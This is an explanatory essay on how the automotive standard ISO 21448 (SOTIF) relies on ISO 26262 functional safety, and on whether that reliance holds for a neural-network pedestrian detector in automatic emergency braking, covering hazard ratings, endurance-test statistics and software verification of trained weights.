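# How ISO 21448 (SOTIF) depends on ISO 26262 functional safety, and whether the dependence holds for AI functions

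## The two standards and how a learned driving function is built

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are voluntary international standards for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that arise when an electrical or electronic (E/E) system malfunctions. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that arise without a malfunction, because the function as specified and built cannot cope with some situation on the road. Engineers who apply one standard assume that colleagues have dealt with the hazards covered by the other. This division of labour suits a function that programmers write line by line, but it is less clear whether it suits a function learned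 from data.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB), which monitors the road ahead and applies the brakes when a collision is imminent, is a convenient test case. In the example here, the AEB relies on a car's front camera and a neural network trained to find pedestrians in the camera's images. This system can hurt people either by failing to brake when someone steps into the road or by braking hard for no reason while another car follows close behind.

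### Malfunctions and ISO 26262

ISO published the first edition of ISO 26262 in 2011 and the second in 2018. The standard adapts IEC 61508, a functional safety standard not specific to cars, for road vehicles. The first edition applied to passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) extended the scope to series-production road vehicles except mopeds. The current edition has twelve parts, from vocabulary to motorcycles, according to the trade publication Autonomous Vehicle International. Most of the engineering content is in Part 3 (the concept phase), Part 4 (the system), Part 5 (hardware) and Part 6 (software).

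The central concept in ISO 26262 is malfunctioning behaviour. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives ISO's definition: a failure or unintended behaviour of an item "with respect to its design intent", where the item is the system under analysis. A hazard is a potential source of harm caused by such behaviour. An AEB system that does exactly what its designers intended is therefore not malfunctioning, even if their intent was unwise, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) excludes the nominal performance of E/E systems from its scope.

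Malfunctions come from two kinds of fault. A random hardware fault, such as a flipped bit in memory or a failed resistor, occurs unpredictably in service and follows a probability distribution. Engineers can estimate how often this happens, and ISO 26262 contains numerical targets for hardware. A systematic fault has a definite cause in specification, design or production. The usual example is a software bug, which is present in every car that runs the software and appears whenever the right conditions recur. Only a change to the design or the process removes a systematic fault, so the defence is disciplined development, with written requirements, reviews and tests.

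How much discipline a system needs depends on what could go wrong. In the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), engineers combine each possible malfunction with the driving situations in which it might occur. They rate every combination, which the standard calls a hazardous event, on three scales. The US road-safety regulator NHTSA reproduces the scales in a study of automated lane centring, a function that steers a car along the middle of its lane:

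- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) through S1 (light and moderate injuries) and S2 (severe injuries, survival probable) to S3 (survival uncertain, or death).
- Exposure is the likelihood of being in the driving situation at all, from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability). NHTSA's analysts gave E4 to situations that fill more than a tenth of operating time.
- Controllability is the ability of the driver or other people involved to avert the harm, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable).

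The three ratings together give the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least stringent, to D.

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
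| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

The table is based on the sum of the three class numbers. A sum of ten gives ASIL D, nine gives C, eight gives B, seven gives A, and anything lower gives QM (quality management). QM is not an ASIL. It means that the company's ordinary quality processes are enough and that ISO 26262 sets no specific safety requirements.

In NHTSA's study, a hazard's rating also depended on whether the driver was engaged. The analysts drew up 48 driving situations for five hazards and gave each hazard the worst rating that any situation produced, as ISO 26262 requires. One hazard was too little steering correction, which lets the car drift out of its lane. At automation level 2, where the system steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, this hazard was rated ASIL B if the design kept the driver engaged and ASIL D if it did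 not. The crash may be equally severe in both cases, but a driver who has looked away cannot be relied on to correct the steering in time.

An AEB malfunction could make the car brake at full force on a clear motorway with another car close behind. A team that rated this hazard S2, E4 and C3 would assign it ASIL C. The team would then set a safety goal, a top-level requirement such as "prevent unintended full braking", which takes the same ASIL. In the functional safety concept, engineers derive functional safety requirements from the goal and allocate them to parts of the system. The brake controller, for instance, might have to reject any AEB request above a fixed force. There can be many such requirements; for lane centring, NHTSA's analysts derived 47 from five safety goals. Engineers refine the requirements at system level under Part 4, then split them into hardware requirements under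 Part 5 and software requirements under Part 6. At each level, they keep the goal's ASIL, which determines which of the standard's requirements apply. Testing then proceeds in the opposite direction, from single software units to the whole vehicle, so engineers draw the process as a V.

### Hazards without a fault: ISO 21448

ISO took up the hazards that ISO 26262 leaves out in January 2019, with a publicly available specification, a type of document that can precede a full standard. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019) addressed emergency systems such as AEB and driver assistance at automation levels 1 and 2. Level 1 automates steering or speed, and level 2 automates both, with the driver watching the road throughout. Developers could consider the specification for higher levels, with the warning that they might need additional measures. In June 2022 ISO (2022)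 replaced it with a full standard for levels 1 to 5. At level 3 the system does the driving in limited conditions but a person must be ready to take over, at level 4 no such person is necessary, and at level 5 the limits on conditions fall away too. The 2022 text also has reworked definitions and a new clause on the period after the customer has the car. (ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, came later.)

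ISO 21448 describes hazards as the end of a causal chain that begins with a triggering condition, a specific feature of a driving scenario that activates a functional insufficiency. This may be an insufficiency of specification, as in ISO's example of an adaptive cruise control whose specified following distance is incomplete, so that the car does not keep a safe gap. Or it may be a performance insufficiency, a technical limit such as the short range of a sensor. When the insufficiency lies in one element of the system, it first causes an output insufficiency, an unsuitable output of that element. Alone or together with other such outputs, this contributes to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. In ISO's AEB example, a car on a highway misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes. The circumstances that led to the confusion are the triggering condition, and the low accuracy of perception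 is the performance insufficiency.

Hazardous behaviour causes harm only if it occurs in a situation where it can hurt someone and nobody gains control in time. People's mistakes can therefore contribute either by triggering the behaviour or by leaving it uncorrected. A driver who switches on a motorway function in town may trigger it directly, so ISO treats this as a potential triggering condition. A driver who falls asleep while supervising a level 2 system does not cause it to steer wrongly, but cannot correct the steering if it does.

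No team can list every triggering condition in advance, so ISO divides driving scenarios into four areas: known and safe (Area 1), known and hazardous (Area 2), unknown and hazardous (Area 3), and unknown and safe (Area 4). The 2019 specification used "unsafe" where the 2022 standard uses "hazardous". The aim is to shrink Areas 2 and 3 until the remaining risk is acceptable. When a test drive reveals a dangerous scenario that nobody had thought of, the scenario moves from Area 3 to Area 2, where engineers can study it. A better sensor, or a restriction on when the function may operate, can then move it to Area 1. Area 4 plays no further part. Nobody can observe the size of Area 3 directly, so the case that it is small enough has to come from design measures, systematic analysis and statistics from long drives.

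Clauses 5 to 13 of the standard form a loop around these areas:

- Clause 5: engineers specify the function and its design, including known limits.
- Clause 6: they identify hazards, evaluate the risk and set acceptance criteria, for example one accident per so many kilometres.
- Clause 7: they search for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions.
- Clause 8: they modify the function where the risk is too high, and update the specification from Clause 5.
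- Clause 9: they plan verification and validation.
- Clauses 10 and 11: they evaluate the known scenarios, then the unknown ones.
- Clause 12: they judge whether the remaining risk permits release. If it does not, they go back to Clause 8.
- Clause 13, new in 2022: they monitor the function in the field and resolve the problems that appear there.

In the 2019 specification, ISO works through the loop, up to release, for an AEB system with a radar sensor. The hazard is unwanted emergency braking in heavy traffic, resulting in a rear-end collision. A manhole cover, a tunnel or a drinks can may return a radar echo that looks like an obstacle. The engineers therefore limit how hard or how long AEB may brake. They then check the known cases on a test track, in simulation or on long drives, and eliminate all of them except the system's reaction to a moving can. They accept this case because they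 assume moving cans are very rare, though ISO gives no figure for how rare. For the unknown scenarios, they use an endurance run representative of the target market. Its target follows the principle that a new system should be, overall, at least as safe as comparable systems already on the road.

The example contains no ASIL. Under the 2019 specification, engineers do not determine an ASIL for a SOTIF hazard, although they may use severity, exposure and controllability to adjust the validation effort. Much of the evidence is statistical, and a typical target in the 2022 standard is an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour.

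### How engineers make a pedestrian detector

A camera-based AEB depends on a neural network, which has its own production process. Engineers first collect images from staged track tests, simulation and ordinary driving. People then label the images, typically by drawing a box around each pedestrian, and someone checks the labels. In training, a program repeatedly runs the images through the network, compares the output with the labels and adjusts the network's weights, often millions of numbers, to reduce the error. The team measures the result against pass/fail criteria such as the rates of missed pedestrians and false alarms. In an annex to the 2019 specification, ISO suggests a second test on separately collected and labelled images, because a network may have learned coincidences in its training data. Once the engineers are satisfied with the results, they freeze the weights, so the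 network does not keep learning in the car. Running the network also requires inference code and an accelerator. The inference code is a conventional program that passes each camera frame through the weights and returns boxes, each with a confidence score. The accelerator is a chip designed for the many multiplications this takes. Whatever the detector has learned about what a pedestrian looks like is in the weights, and no programmer writes it down.

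### A crashed processor and a pedestrian in low sun

Ordinary code then takes the detector's boxes, discards those with low confidence scores, follows the rest from frame to frame and requests braking when a collision is close. If the accelerator chip locks up as a pedestrian steps off the kerb, no boxes arrive and the car does not brake. ISO 26262 covers this case because the detector did not work as designed, whether a random hardware fault or a software bug caused the lock-up. A standard remedy is a watchdog, a separate timer that resets the chip when the chip stops sending its regular signal. The car also warns the driver that AEB is unavailable.

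The car can also fail to brake while the chip is running properly, if the sun is low behind the pedestrian. ISO lists a rising sun in front of the vehicle among the conditions that can impair a camera. Glare washes out the pedestrian's outline, the confidence score falls below the threshold, the code discards the box, and the car does not brake. The chip multiplied correctly, the code ran as written, and the weights are unchanged, so a watchdog has no malfunction to detect. In the terms of ISO 21448, low sun is the triggering condition, poor detection in glare is the performance insufficiency, the missing box is the output insufficiency, and the failure to brake is the hazardous behaviour. The remedies also differ from those for a chip fault: more training images with low sun, a better camera, a radar beside it, or a restriction on the function. In one of ISO's examples, a system whose camera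 is blinded by afternoon sun continues with restricted authority, using radar and other sensors.

The outcome for the pedestrian is the same in both cases. ISO acknowledges in the 2019 specification that the effects at vehicle level can be identical, so that engineers can identify hazards in much the same way under both standards. The cases differ in their cause. In an annex on AEB, ISO sorts the causes of hazardous events into hardware failures, which Part 5 of ISO 26262 addresses; systematic software failures, which Part 6 addresses; and unintended behaviour due to performance limitations, which ISO 21448 addresses.

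A single feature can fall under both standards. The limit on braking force in the radar example makes a false detection less harmful, and ISO counts it as part of the intended behaviour, so choosing its value is SOTIF work. If a bug or a broken component disables the limit and the car brakes at full force, that is a malfunction, and ISO 26262 applies. These cases are easy to tell apart because the limit is specified as a number, and a measurement can show whether the car keeps to it. A pedestrian detector has no such specification of the right values for its weights.

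## What ISO 21448 assumes about ISO 26262, and what the assumption does

The Introduction to the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 explicitly assumes that companies use ISO 26262 to deal with random hardware faults and systematic faults, including software bugs. The Scope then excludes these faults from the document. The exclusion only limits what SOTIF engineers have to examine, but the assumption also treats the excluded faults as dealt with. Engineers who work on glare under ISO 21448, for example, take for granted that colleagues have dealt with a chip that locks up.

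The dependence is mutual. In the same Introduction, ISO writes that ISO 26262 "assumes that the intended functionality is safe" and addresses faults that make the system deviate from that functionality and so cause hazards. ISO added this sentence in 2022. In the 2019 specification, ISO stated the assumption about faults and called the two sets of activities complementary, but did not mention what ISO 26262 assumes. Part 3 of ISO 26262 is consistent with ISO 21448's description because it excludes nominal performance from its scope. But a standard can exclude a subject without assuming anything about it, so the wording in ISO 21448 makes a stronger claim than the exclusion in Part 3.

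The gap between the standards became clear while ISO was revising ISO 26262 between 2016 and 2018, according to *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aircraft, rail and car industries, some of whom also worked on SOTIF. Equipment could violate a safety goal without any failure, and a separate working group took up the problem. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) describes the SOTIF process as augmenting ISO 26262 with its own hazard analysis and safety concept. In both accounts, the SOTIF standard extends ISO 26262, which helps to explain why it presupposes the older standard.

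### Which standard covers which cause

In the 2022 Introduction, ISO lists the possible causes of hazardous events and the standards that cover them. In abridged form:

| Cause of the hazardous event | Standards that cover it |
|---|---|
| Faults of the E/E system | ISO 26262 |
| Functional insufficiencies | ISO 21448 |
| Poor design of the human-machine interface, e.g. one that confuses or overloads the user | ISO 21448; European Statement of Principles on human-machine interface |
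| Functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms | ISO 21448 |
| The technology itself, e.g. a lidar beam that damages eyes | Specific standards, e.g. IEC 60825 |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | ISO 21448; ISO 26262 |
| An attack on a security vulnerability | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| Active infrastructure, communication between vehicles, external systems | ISO 21448; ISO 20077; ISO 26262; IEC 61508 |
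| The vehicle's surroundings, e.g. other road users, weather, electromagnetic interference | ISO 21448; ISO 26262; standards on electromagnetic interference |

The 2019 version had no row for artificial intelligence, and ISO drew some of the borders between standards differently. A confusing display fell partly under ISO 26262. Messages from roadside equipment or other vehicles fell under ISO 26262 and ISO 20077, but not under the SOTIF specification. The hazards did not change between 2019 and 2022, so the borders are partly a matter of agreement.

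The rows also overlap. Low sun that hides a pedestrian from the camera fits both the row for the vehicle's surroundings and the row for functional insufficiencies. Because the detector is a neural network, it also fits the row for AI-based algorithms. The list therefore works as an index of responsibilities, and one hazard can fall under several of them. The Scope sharply separates E/E faults from functional insufficiencies by excluding the faults from ISO 21448. The AI row contains only functional insufficiencies, so a locked-up accelerator chip or a bug in the inference code belongs in the first row with other E/E faults.

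### How binding the assumption is

The 2022 text of ISO 21448 gives little support for reading the assumption as a requirement to apply ISO 26262 before claiming conformity with ISO 21448. Its only normative reference, meaning a document whose content forms part of the requirements, is ISO 26262-1, the vocabulary. The ISO 26262 series as a whole appears only in the bibliography, as item 25. The assumption itself is in the Introduction, where ISO's drafting rules do not allow requirements.

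The ISO 26262 vocabulary nevertheless links the two standards. ISO 21448 takes two definitions from it: risk, which combines the probability and severity of harm, and unreasonable risk, which is risk that people judge unacceptable in a certain context by society's moral concepts. Engineers under both standards thus work towards the same end point, which matters when someone wants to combine their results. ISO 21448 also adapts the definition of a hazard, replacing "malfunctioning" with "hazardous". The 2019 specification cited the 2018 edition of the vocabulary. The 2022 standard cites it without a date, so the latest edition applies, and a new definition in ISO 26262 carries over to any term that ISO 21448 does not define itself. The 2022 standard is still current in 2026, though under review.

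The body of the standard also covers functional safety, in subclause 4.4.1, "Quality management, systems engineering and functional safety". This is part of clause 4.4, on the management of SOTIF activities and supporting processes, and takes up about a page at most in the 2022 text. Whatever the subclause requires of a company's functional safety process, it cannot make Parts 3 to 6 of ISO 26262 mandatory, because those parts would then have to be normative references.

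The 2019 specification is explicit about what a company had to do. ISO made only the stated objectives of Clauses 5 to 12 normative, and a company could claim compliance by listing them and arguing that it had achieved them. Before release, reviewers asked four questions:

- Did the validation strategy take in all specified use cases?
- Can the function reach a state without unreasonable risk when necessary?
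- Did the team do enough verification and validation to meet the acceptance criteria?
- If hazardous unintended behaviour did turn up, is there evidence that the risk is still reasonable?

The answers led to acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection. None of the questions concerned whether the ISO 26262 work was complete. ISO mentions only the reverse, that functional safety assessors may consider the SOTIF results.

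A car may also contain parts to which ISO 26262 never applied. The scope of the first edition, as given in BSI's *Road vehicles functional safety management of functional safety*, exempts systems that were already in production or under development when the standard came out. If a company develops such a system further, only the modifications have to follow ISO 26262. A team that reuses an old brake controller therefore cannot rely on the assumption without checking it.

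The assumption is therefore weak as an obligation. A company that disregarded it might not break any requirement of ISO 21448, but its argument for releasing the car would be missing a premise.

### Two processes at once

In the 2019 specification, teams do the SOTIF and ISO 26262 work during product development, typically over several iterations. ISO does not expect them to finish the ISO 26262 work first. The specification also outlines possible interactions between the two processes. Teams can share information between them from the start, because the functional description in one may overlap with the item definition in the other. In 2022 ISO added that engineers can include aspects of both standards when they write requirements.

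Each process also changes the input to the other. If the SOTIF team adds a radar because the camera performs badly in glare, the functional safety engineers have new faults to analyse in the radar's power supply, processor and software. If they then add a watchdog that resets a locked-up chip and leaves the car without AEB for two seconds, the SOTIF team has to consider whether that gap is acceptable and whether the driver understands the warning. ISO 26262 comes first only in the logic of the argument, because a conclusion about insufficiencies relies on the control of faults.

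The two standards' mutual assumptions would be circular if each team could show only that its part is safe provided the other part is. Both claims would then be true even if neither part were safe. The standards avoid this because each team can establish something independently. Functional safety engineers can show that the car keeps to its intended behaviour with very few exceptions, even if that behaviour is unwise. SOTIF engineers can show that the intended behaviour is acceptable without showing that a particular car achieves it. ISO counts inherent limits of the components and technology as part of intended behaviour, so a camera that performs poorly in glare can still be behaving as intended. Both teams need a description of the intended behaviour that exists separately from the finished product, so that functional safety engineers can compare the car with it and SOTIF engineers can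 judge whether it is acceptable.

### The argument written out

An acceptable level of safety, ISO writes, requires the absence of unreasonable risk from every hazard associated with the intended functionality and its implementation, whether the hazard comes from failures or from insufficiencies. With the assumption in place, the argument for a function such as AEB has five steps:

1. Every relevant cause of a hazardous event is a fault, a functional insufficiency or a combination of the two, apart from causes such as cyberattacks that other standards cover.
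2. Work under ISO 26262 keeps the risk from faults low.
3. Work under ISO 21448 keeps the risk from functional insufficiencies low.
4. The risks are still acceptable when added together, including the risk from combinations.
5. The total risk is therefore acceptable.

The total risk is R = F + I + J, where F is the risk from faults alone, I is the risk from insufficiencies alone, and J is the risk from faults and insufficiencies acting together. R can be unacceptable even when F and I are both low, as ISO's method for setting a target illustrates.

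ISO derives the acceptable rate of unwanted automatic emergency braking from accident statistics in an annex to the 2019 specification. If N cars drive K kilometres each per year and have A rear-end collisions on roads with a certain speed limit, the average distance between collisions is NK/A. A simulation of one car following another, using known distributions of distance and reaction time, gives the probability P that an unwanted braking ends in a collision. The team has to validate the system over a distance of c × P × NK/A, where c is a coefficient that guards against setting this distance too low. With invented figures of 10 million cars, 10,000 km per car and 10,000 collisions, there is one collision every 10 million km. If one unwanted braking in ten ends in a collision, the target is 1 million km times c.

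ISO aims for owners to face no higher risk of a rear-end collision than in a car without AEB. A collision counts against that limit whether the car braked because of a flipped bit or because it mistook a manhole cover for an obstacle. If false detections use up the limit, any added risk from malfunctions exceeds it. A team could reserve part of the limit for hardware faults, whose rate it can estimate, but ISO 26262 gives no rate for software bugs. The coefficient c might leave enough room for them, but ISO introduces it for other reasons, such as accidents in which the braking was justified, so somebody would have to check whether the room is sufficient.

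The assumption completes the argument's list of causes, lets engineers treat test results as evidence about the design, and lets them rely on the monitors and fallbacks that SOTIF measures need.

### Completing the list of causes

In the same annex, ISO models AEB with three quantities: the probability that there is an object ahead, the probability of a collision with it, and the time left before the collision. The system brakes when both probabilities exceed their thresholds and the time is below its threshold. An engineer can work backwards from this rule to find out how the car could brake on an empty road. The probability of an object may be too high because a manhole cover returned a strong radar echo, which is an insufficiency, or because a memory error changed the stored value, which is a fault. The time may be too short because the system estimated the speed of a rolling can incorrectly,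 or because a programmer confused two units.

Under ISO 21448, the engineer investigates only the manhole cover and the can. Without the assumption, the memory error and the confused units would remain unaddressed, and even a perfect analysis of the insufficiencies would not support a conclusion about unwanted braking as a whole.

Hazards that require both a fault and an insufficiency are harder to assign to one standard. Suppose the system requires a probability of 0.8 before it accepts that there is an object, and a manhole cover produces 0.6. The car drives on. If a memory error lowers the threshold to 0.5, the car still drives normally on a clear road, but it may brake at the manhole cover, provided the other two conditions also hold. ISO's 2022 definitions include a term for insufficiencies of several elements that are hazardous only together, "multiple-point functional insufficiency",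 but no term for a fault that is hazardous only together with an insufficiency.

The definitions do allow for the case, because a scenario consists of scenes, and a scene can include failures of parts of the system as well as the weather and the road. A SOTIF team can therefore examine how the car reacts to a manhole cover while one of its parts has failed. But the team could also cite the Scope's exclusion of faults and leave the case to the functional safety engineers, who may consider the memory error harmless. The list of causes is complete only if someone has taken responsibility for examining such combinations.

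### Treating a test drive as evidence about the design

The exclusion of faults extends to testing. In the 2019 specification, ISO describes verification and validation as work on hazardous behaviour "excluding the faults addressed by the ISO 26262 series". If a test car brakes for no apparent reason, engineers have to determine whether the cause was a fault, such as a loose camera connector, which functional safety covers, or a limitation of the detector, such as mistaking a shadow for a pedestrian, which SOTIF covers.

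A team that mistakes a fault for a weakness in the design wastes work. If it blames the detector for the loose connector, for example, it will collect new training images that don't fix the problem. A hidden fault can also make the design look better than it is. If a bug in the test cars suppresses brake requests, an endurance run to check for unwanted braking will record none, however poor the detector is. If the team can assume that its colleagues have dealt with faults, it can treat a run without unwanted braking as evidence about the design. That evidence is valuable because every car of the model shares the design.

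ISO gives a formula for the length of such a run. If hazardous events occur at a constant rate of λ per hour and independently of one another, their number follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of no event in T hours is then e^(−λT). To be confident at level α that the true rate is below λ, a team drives without an event until this probability has fallen to 1 − α:

T = −ln(1 − α) / λ

(The printed text has a rate "greater than or equal to" λ here, evidently a slip for a lower rate.)

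At 95% confidence, T hours without an event give an upper bound of about 3/T on the event rate, because −ln(0.05) ≈ 3. ISO expresses the target rate as a symbol, without a value. If the target is 10⁻⁷ per hour, demonstrating it takes about 3 × 10⁷ hours without an event. That is more than 3,400 years of continuous driving for one car, or nearly three and a half years for a thousand cars. At 63% confidence, which ISO gives as a special case, 10⁷ hours are enough.

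After a single event, the same Poisson model requires a much longer run, about 4.7 × 10⁷ hours in total at 95% confidence. If the event comes early, almost all of those hours remain, so the team has to drive further than if it had reset the counter to zero. ISO warns of this effect, citing Littlewood and Wright's 1997 work on testing safety-critical software. It also concedes that the distances can be impractical and allows simulated kilometres and experience with similar systems to replace part of the driving.

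Suppose a manufacturer completes the run anyway. Ten thousand new cars with one software build each drive 3,000 hours within a year, on roads that represent the market, and no hazardous event occurs. For these cars in that year, the bound holds without any assumption about ISO 26262. It covers all causes together, including bugs and early hardware failures, as long as nobody removes events from the record. Test drives do expose faults in practice, and in the annex with the formula, ISO expects teams to remove "bugs" as testing proceeds. The manufacturer needs the assumption to draw conclusions about cars that are older or have different software.

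A customer may keep a car for fifteen years, and over that time connectors corrode and solder joints crack. No test car was more than a year old. Suppose cars more than five years old will account for half of the model's driving hours on the road. The lifetime average is then the mean of the rates for younger and older cars. Even if the test result held for all the younger cars, it would show only that their rate is below 10⁻⁷. If the older cars have a rate of 10⁻⁶, the average is about 5.5 × 10⁻⁷, more than five times the target, and the test result would have been the same. Adding some old cars to the test fleet helps only a little. If they contribute 1% of the hours, the bound for old cars is 10⁻⁵ per hour.

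SOTIF work does address ageing. The 2019 specification lists accelerated life tests for sensors and actuators and ageing checks for the integrated system. It also suggests collecting data with cameras across the expected range of focus and with radars of different sensitivity. Such tests can show how a worn or slightly blurred camera affects detection. But teams choose which of them to run, and the tests are a poor guide to how often parts will fail outright after ten years. The manufacturer relies on the hardware analysis under ISO 26262 to estimate that.

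A software update raises a similar problem, because the 3 × 10⁷ hours were run on the build that was in the cars at the time. For every release, ISO 21448 calls for retesting the triggering conditions that had led to hazardous behaviour and running regression tests on functions that depend on the change. Teams can test less if they have a proper rationale. These tests cover known scenarios, but the long run was meant to find unknown ones. Repeating it for each of four annual releases would take 1.2 × 10⁸ hours a year.

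Carrying the old hours over instead requires an argument that the update has not introduced new faults or disturbed the rest of the system. ISO gives no reason to assume this. Its curve for the average distance between unintended behaviours rises during development, can drop when the team adds a feature, and rises again as the team removes the new bugs. For conventional software, ISO 26262 provides much of the argument. Delseny and colleagues list traceable requirements at several levels, tests at several levels, and configuration management for everything in the software life cycle. With these, an engineer can trace a change in the braking code to the requirements and units it affects, and show that the other units are unchanged.

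### Securing the monitors and fallbacks

Many measures against insufficiencies are themselves electronic and can fail. In the 2019 specification, ISO gives the example of a camera-based lane keeping system that steers the car back when it drifts. Drivers may come to rely on it and take their hands off the wheel, and then they cannot correct an unwanted steering movement in time. The engineers add a sensor to detect hands on the wheel, and a warning when there are none. They test the sensor on a rig, study drivers in a simulator, and do a long endurance run. Only deliberate tampering with the wheel fools the sensor. ISO counts this as abuse, and the team accepts the remaining risk.

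Now suppose the sensor's circuit fails so that it always reports hands on the wheel. The warning never comes, and the risk the team had reduced returns, even though lane detection works as well as before. ISO 26262 covers detecting such a failure.

ISO's validation plan for AEB relies heavily on a mechanism of this kind. The system may brake at up to 0.9 g, but only between 5 and 80 km/h, and safety mechanisms in the sensor and the brakes prevent it from acting outside this range. The plan therefore assigns 60% of data collection to speeds up to 40 km/h, 40% to speeds from 41 to 80 km/h, and none to higher speeds. If a bug disables the limit, a false detection at 120 km/h could make the car brake hard on a motorway, and the plan provides no data for that speed.

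Faults and insufficiencies can also lead to the same fallback. In its 2022 definitions, ISO describes the fallback for the driving task as a response by the driver or the system that may follow a failure or a detected functional insufficiency. One expected outcome is a minimal risk condition, such as a car stopped on the hard shoulder. ISO calls this condition the counterpart of the safe state in ISO 26262. A car that is meant to stop when fog blinds its sensors needs a working processor and brakes to do so.

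ISO 26262 can ensure that a monitor runs, but not that it recognises every dangerous situation. Mohseni and colleagues note that both standards suggest monitoring while the car is driving. Conventional monitors use fixed rules to detect a hardware error, a software crash or an exit from the operational design domain. Predicting that a neural network is about to miss a pedestrian is a different kind of task, because a network can be wrong with high confidence. A monitor that does this has insufficiencies of its own, which the assumption about faults does not cover.

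How carefully the monitor's hardware and software are developed also depends on its ASIL. In the lane keeping example, the functional safety engineers may reason that a failed hand sensor does not steer the car, and so rate the failure QM. The assumption that ISO 26262 covers the sensor's faults is then formally true, but the SOTIF argument relies on a part that received only ordinary quality management. Because a SOTIF hazard has no ASIL, this reliance does not automatically raise the sensor's rating. The two teams have to notice the reliance and agree on a suitable rating.

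### What has to be true of a learned component

For conventional software, engineers have long experience with the premises behind all this. For a detector whose behaviour is in its weights, each premise needs a test of its own:

- **Systematic faults are under control.** The requirements, reviews and tests of ISO 26262 apply readily to the inference code. It is less clear what they can establish about weights that no programmer wrote. Retraining can also change all the weights at once, which undermines the usual argument for carrying test hours over from one build to the next.
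- **Engineers can tell faults from insufficiencies.** The exclusion in the Scope and the sorting of test results both depend on this, although ISO concedes that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults.
- **Random hardware faults are under control.** For a neural network, this means knowing which flipped bits make a pedestrian disappear and which have no effect, and detecting the dangerous ones in time.
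- **The rating sends rigour where the risk is.** The ASIL reflects the harm that a malfunction could do. Much of the risk from a learned detector may come from situations in which every part of it is working as designed.

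## The software evidence of ISO 26262 applied to a trained network

ISO 21448 leaves software bugs and other systematic faults to ISO 26262, which deals with bugs mainly in Part 6. Part 6 sets no target rate for bugs. It relies on the principle that sufficiently rigorous development reduces the remaining risk from software failures to an acceptable level, which *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) calls the safety assurance principle. Systematic faults in a pedestrian detector are therefore under control only if Part 6's development steps still work when trained weights determine the detector's behaviour.

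These steps produce evidence about individual software components. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), the 2018 edition requires a specification of the software safety requirements, verification of each unit, verification of the integrated software, and tests of the software embedded in its hardware. An architecture and a unit design link the requirements to the code. An assessor should be able to follow the links from a line of code back to a hazard.

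### From a requirement to a tested unit

The example AEB contains a braking unit, which programmers wrote, and a detector, which engineers trained. A software safety requirement for the braking unit might be to request braking within 50 milliseconds once the time to collision falls below one second. For any input, an engineer can decide whether the output complies. A requirement for the detector might be to report every pedestrian within 40 metres, but nobody has a complete definition of a pedestrian in a camera image. Salay and Czarnecki try out some rules. Describing a pedestrian as a standing figure with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head leaves out a person in a wheelchair, and requiring a height of less than eight feet does not exclude dustbins. Formal logic does not help, because a rule about legs and arms needs definitions of legs and arms, which are no easier to give in pixels.

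Engineers can still specify parts of the behaviour, such as the format and timing of the boxes, or that the network still recognises a pedestrian when the image shifts by one pixel. They can also specify the training images, but these cover a finite number of cases, while a specification also applies to inputs that nobody has collected. Some networks in aviation have a complete reference. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites work on networks that compress the lookup tables of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers can check such a network against the table it replaces, but no such table exists for recognising pedestrians.

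When designing the architecture, engineers divide the software into components with fixed interfaces and decide how to detect and handle errors. Much of this still applies when the software contains a network. Range checks on inputs and outputs, for instance, do not depend on how a component works inside. Plausibility checks are limited to what the partial specification covers, so they can reject a "pedestrian" four metres tall but have no rule for detecting that a pedestrian is missing. The detector has layers, but *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) describes these as a generic execution layer that gets its function from training. Any recognisable sub-functions that emerge inside can change arbitrarily in the next training run. Dividing the function into components is hardest for end-to-end models, which turn sensor data directly into steering.

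Part 6 lists principles for unit design and code, such as initialising variables, limiting the use of pointers and avoiding recursion, which prevent faults and keep the code readable for inspection. An inspector of the braking unit may notice a speed in kilometres per hour where the formula needs metres per second, and can trace each line to a requirement. The detector's inference code can be inspected in the same way, but no inspector can judge whether the two-millionth weight should be 0.12 or 0.13, or trace that weight to a requirement. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review of verification methods for machine learning, names inspection and structural code coverage among the Part 6 practices that need special treatment if a network counts as a software unit. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017) proposes replacing the tracing of requirements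 to code with tracing each neuron to the conditions that activate it, but achieves this only partially in its own case study.

Engineers can still unit test a trained network against whatever requirements it has, but they may not be able to fix a failure. Salay and Czarnecki read Part 6 as treating every failure on a known test case as serious at every ASIL, because engineers can eliminate all software errors on known inputs. When the braking unit fails a test, a programmer finds the cause and repairs it. A detector typically misses some pedestrians in its test set, and there is no faulty line of code to repair. The team can add similar images and retrain the detector, but this may not correct the miss.

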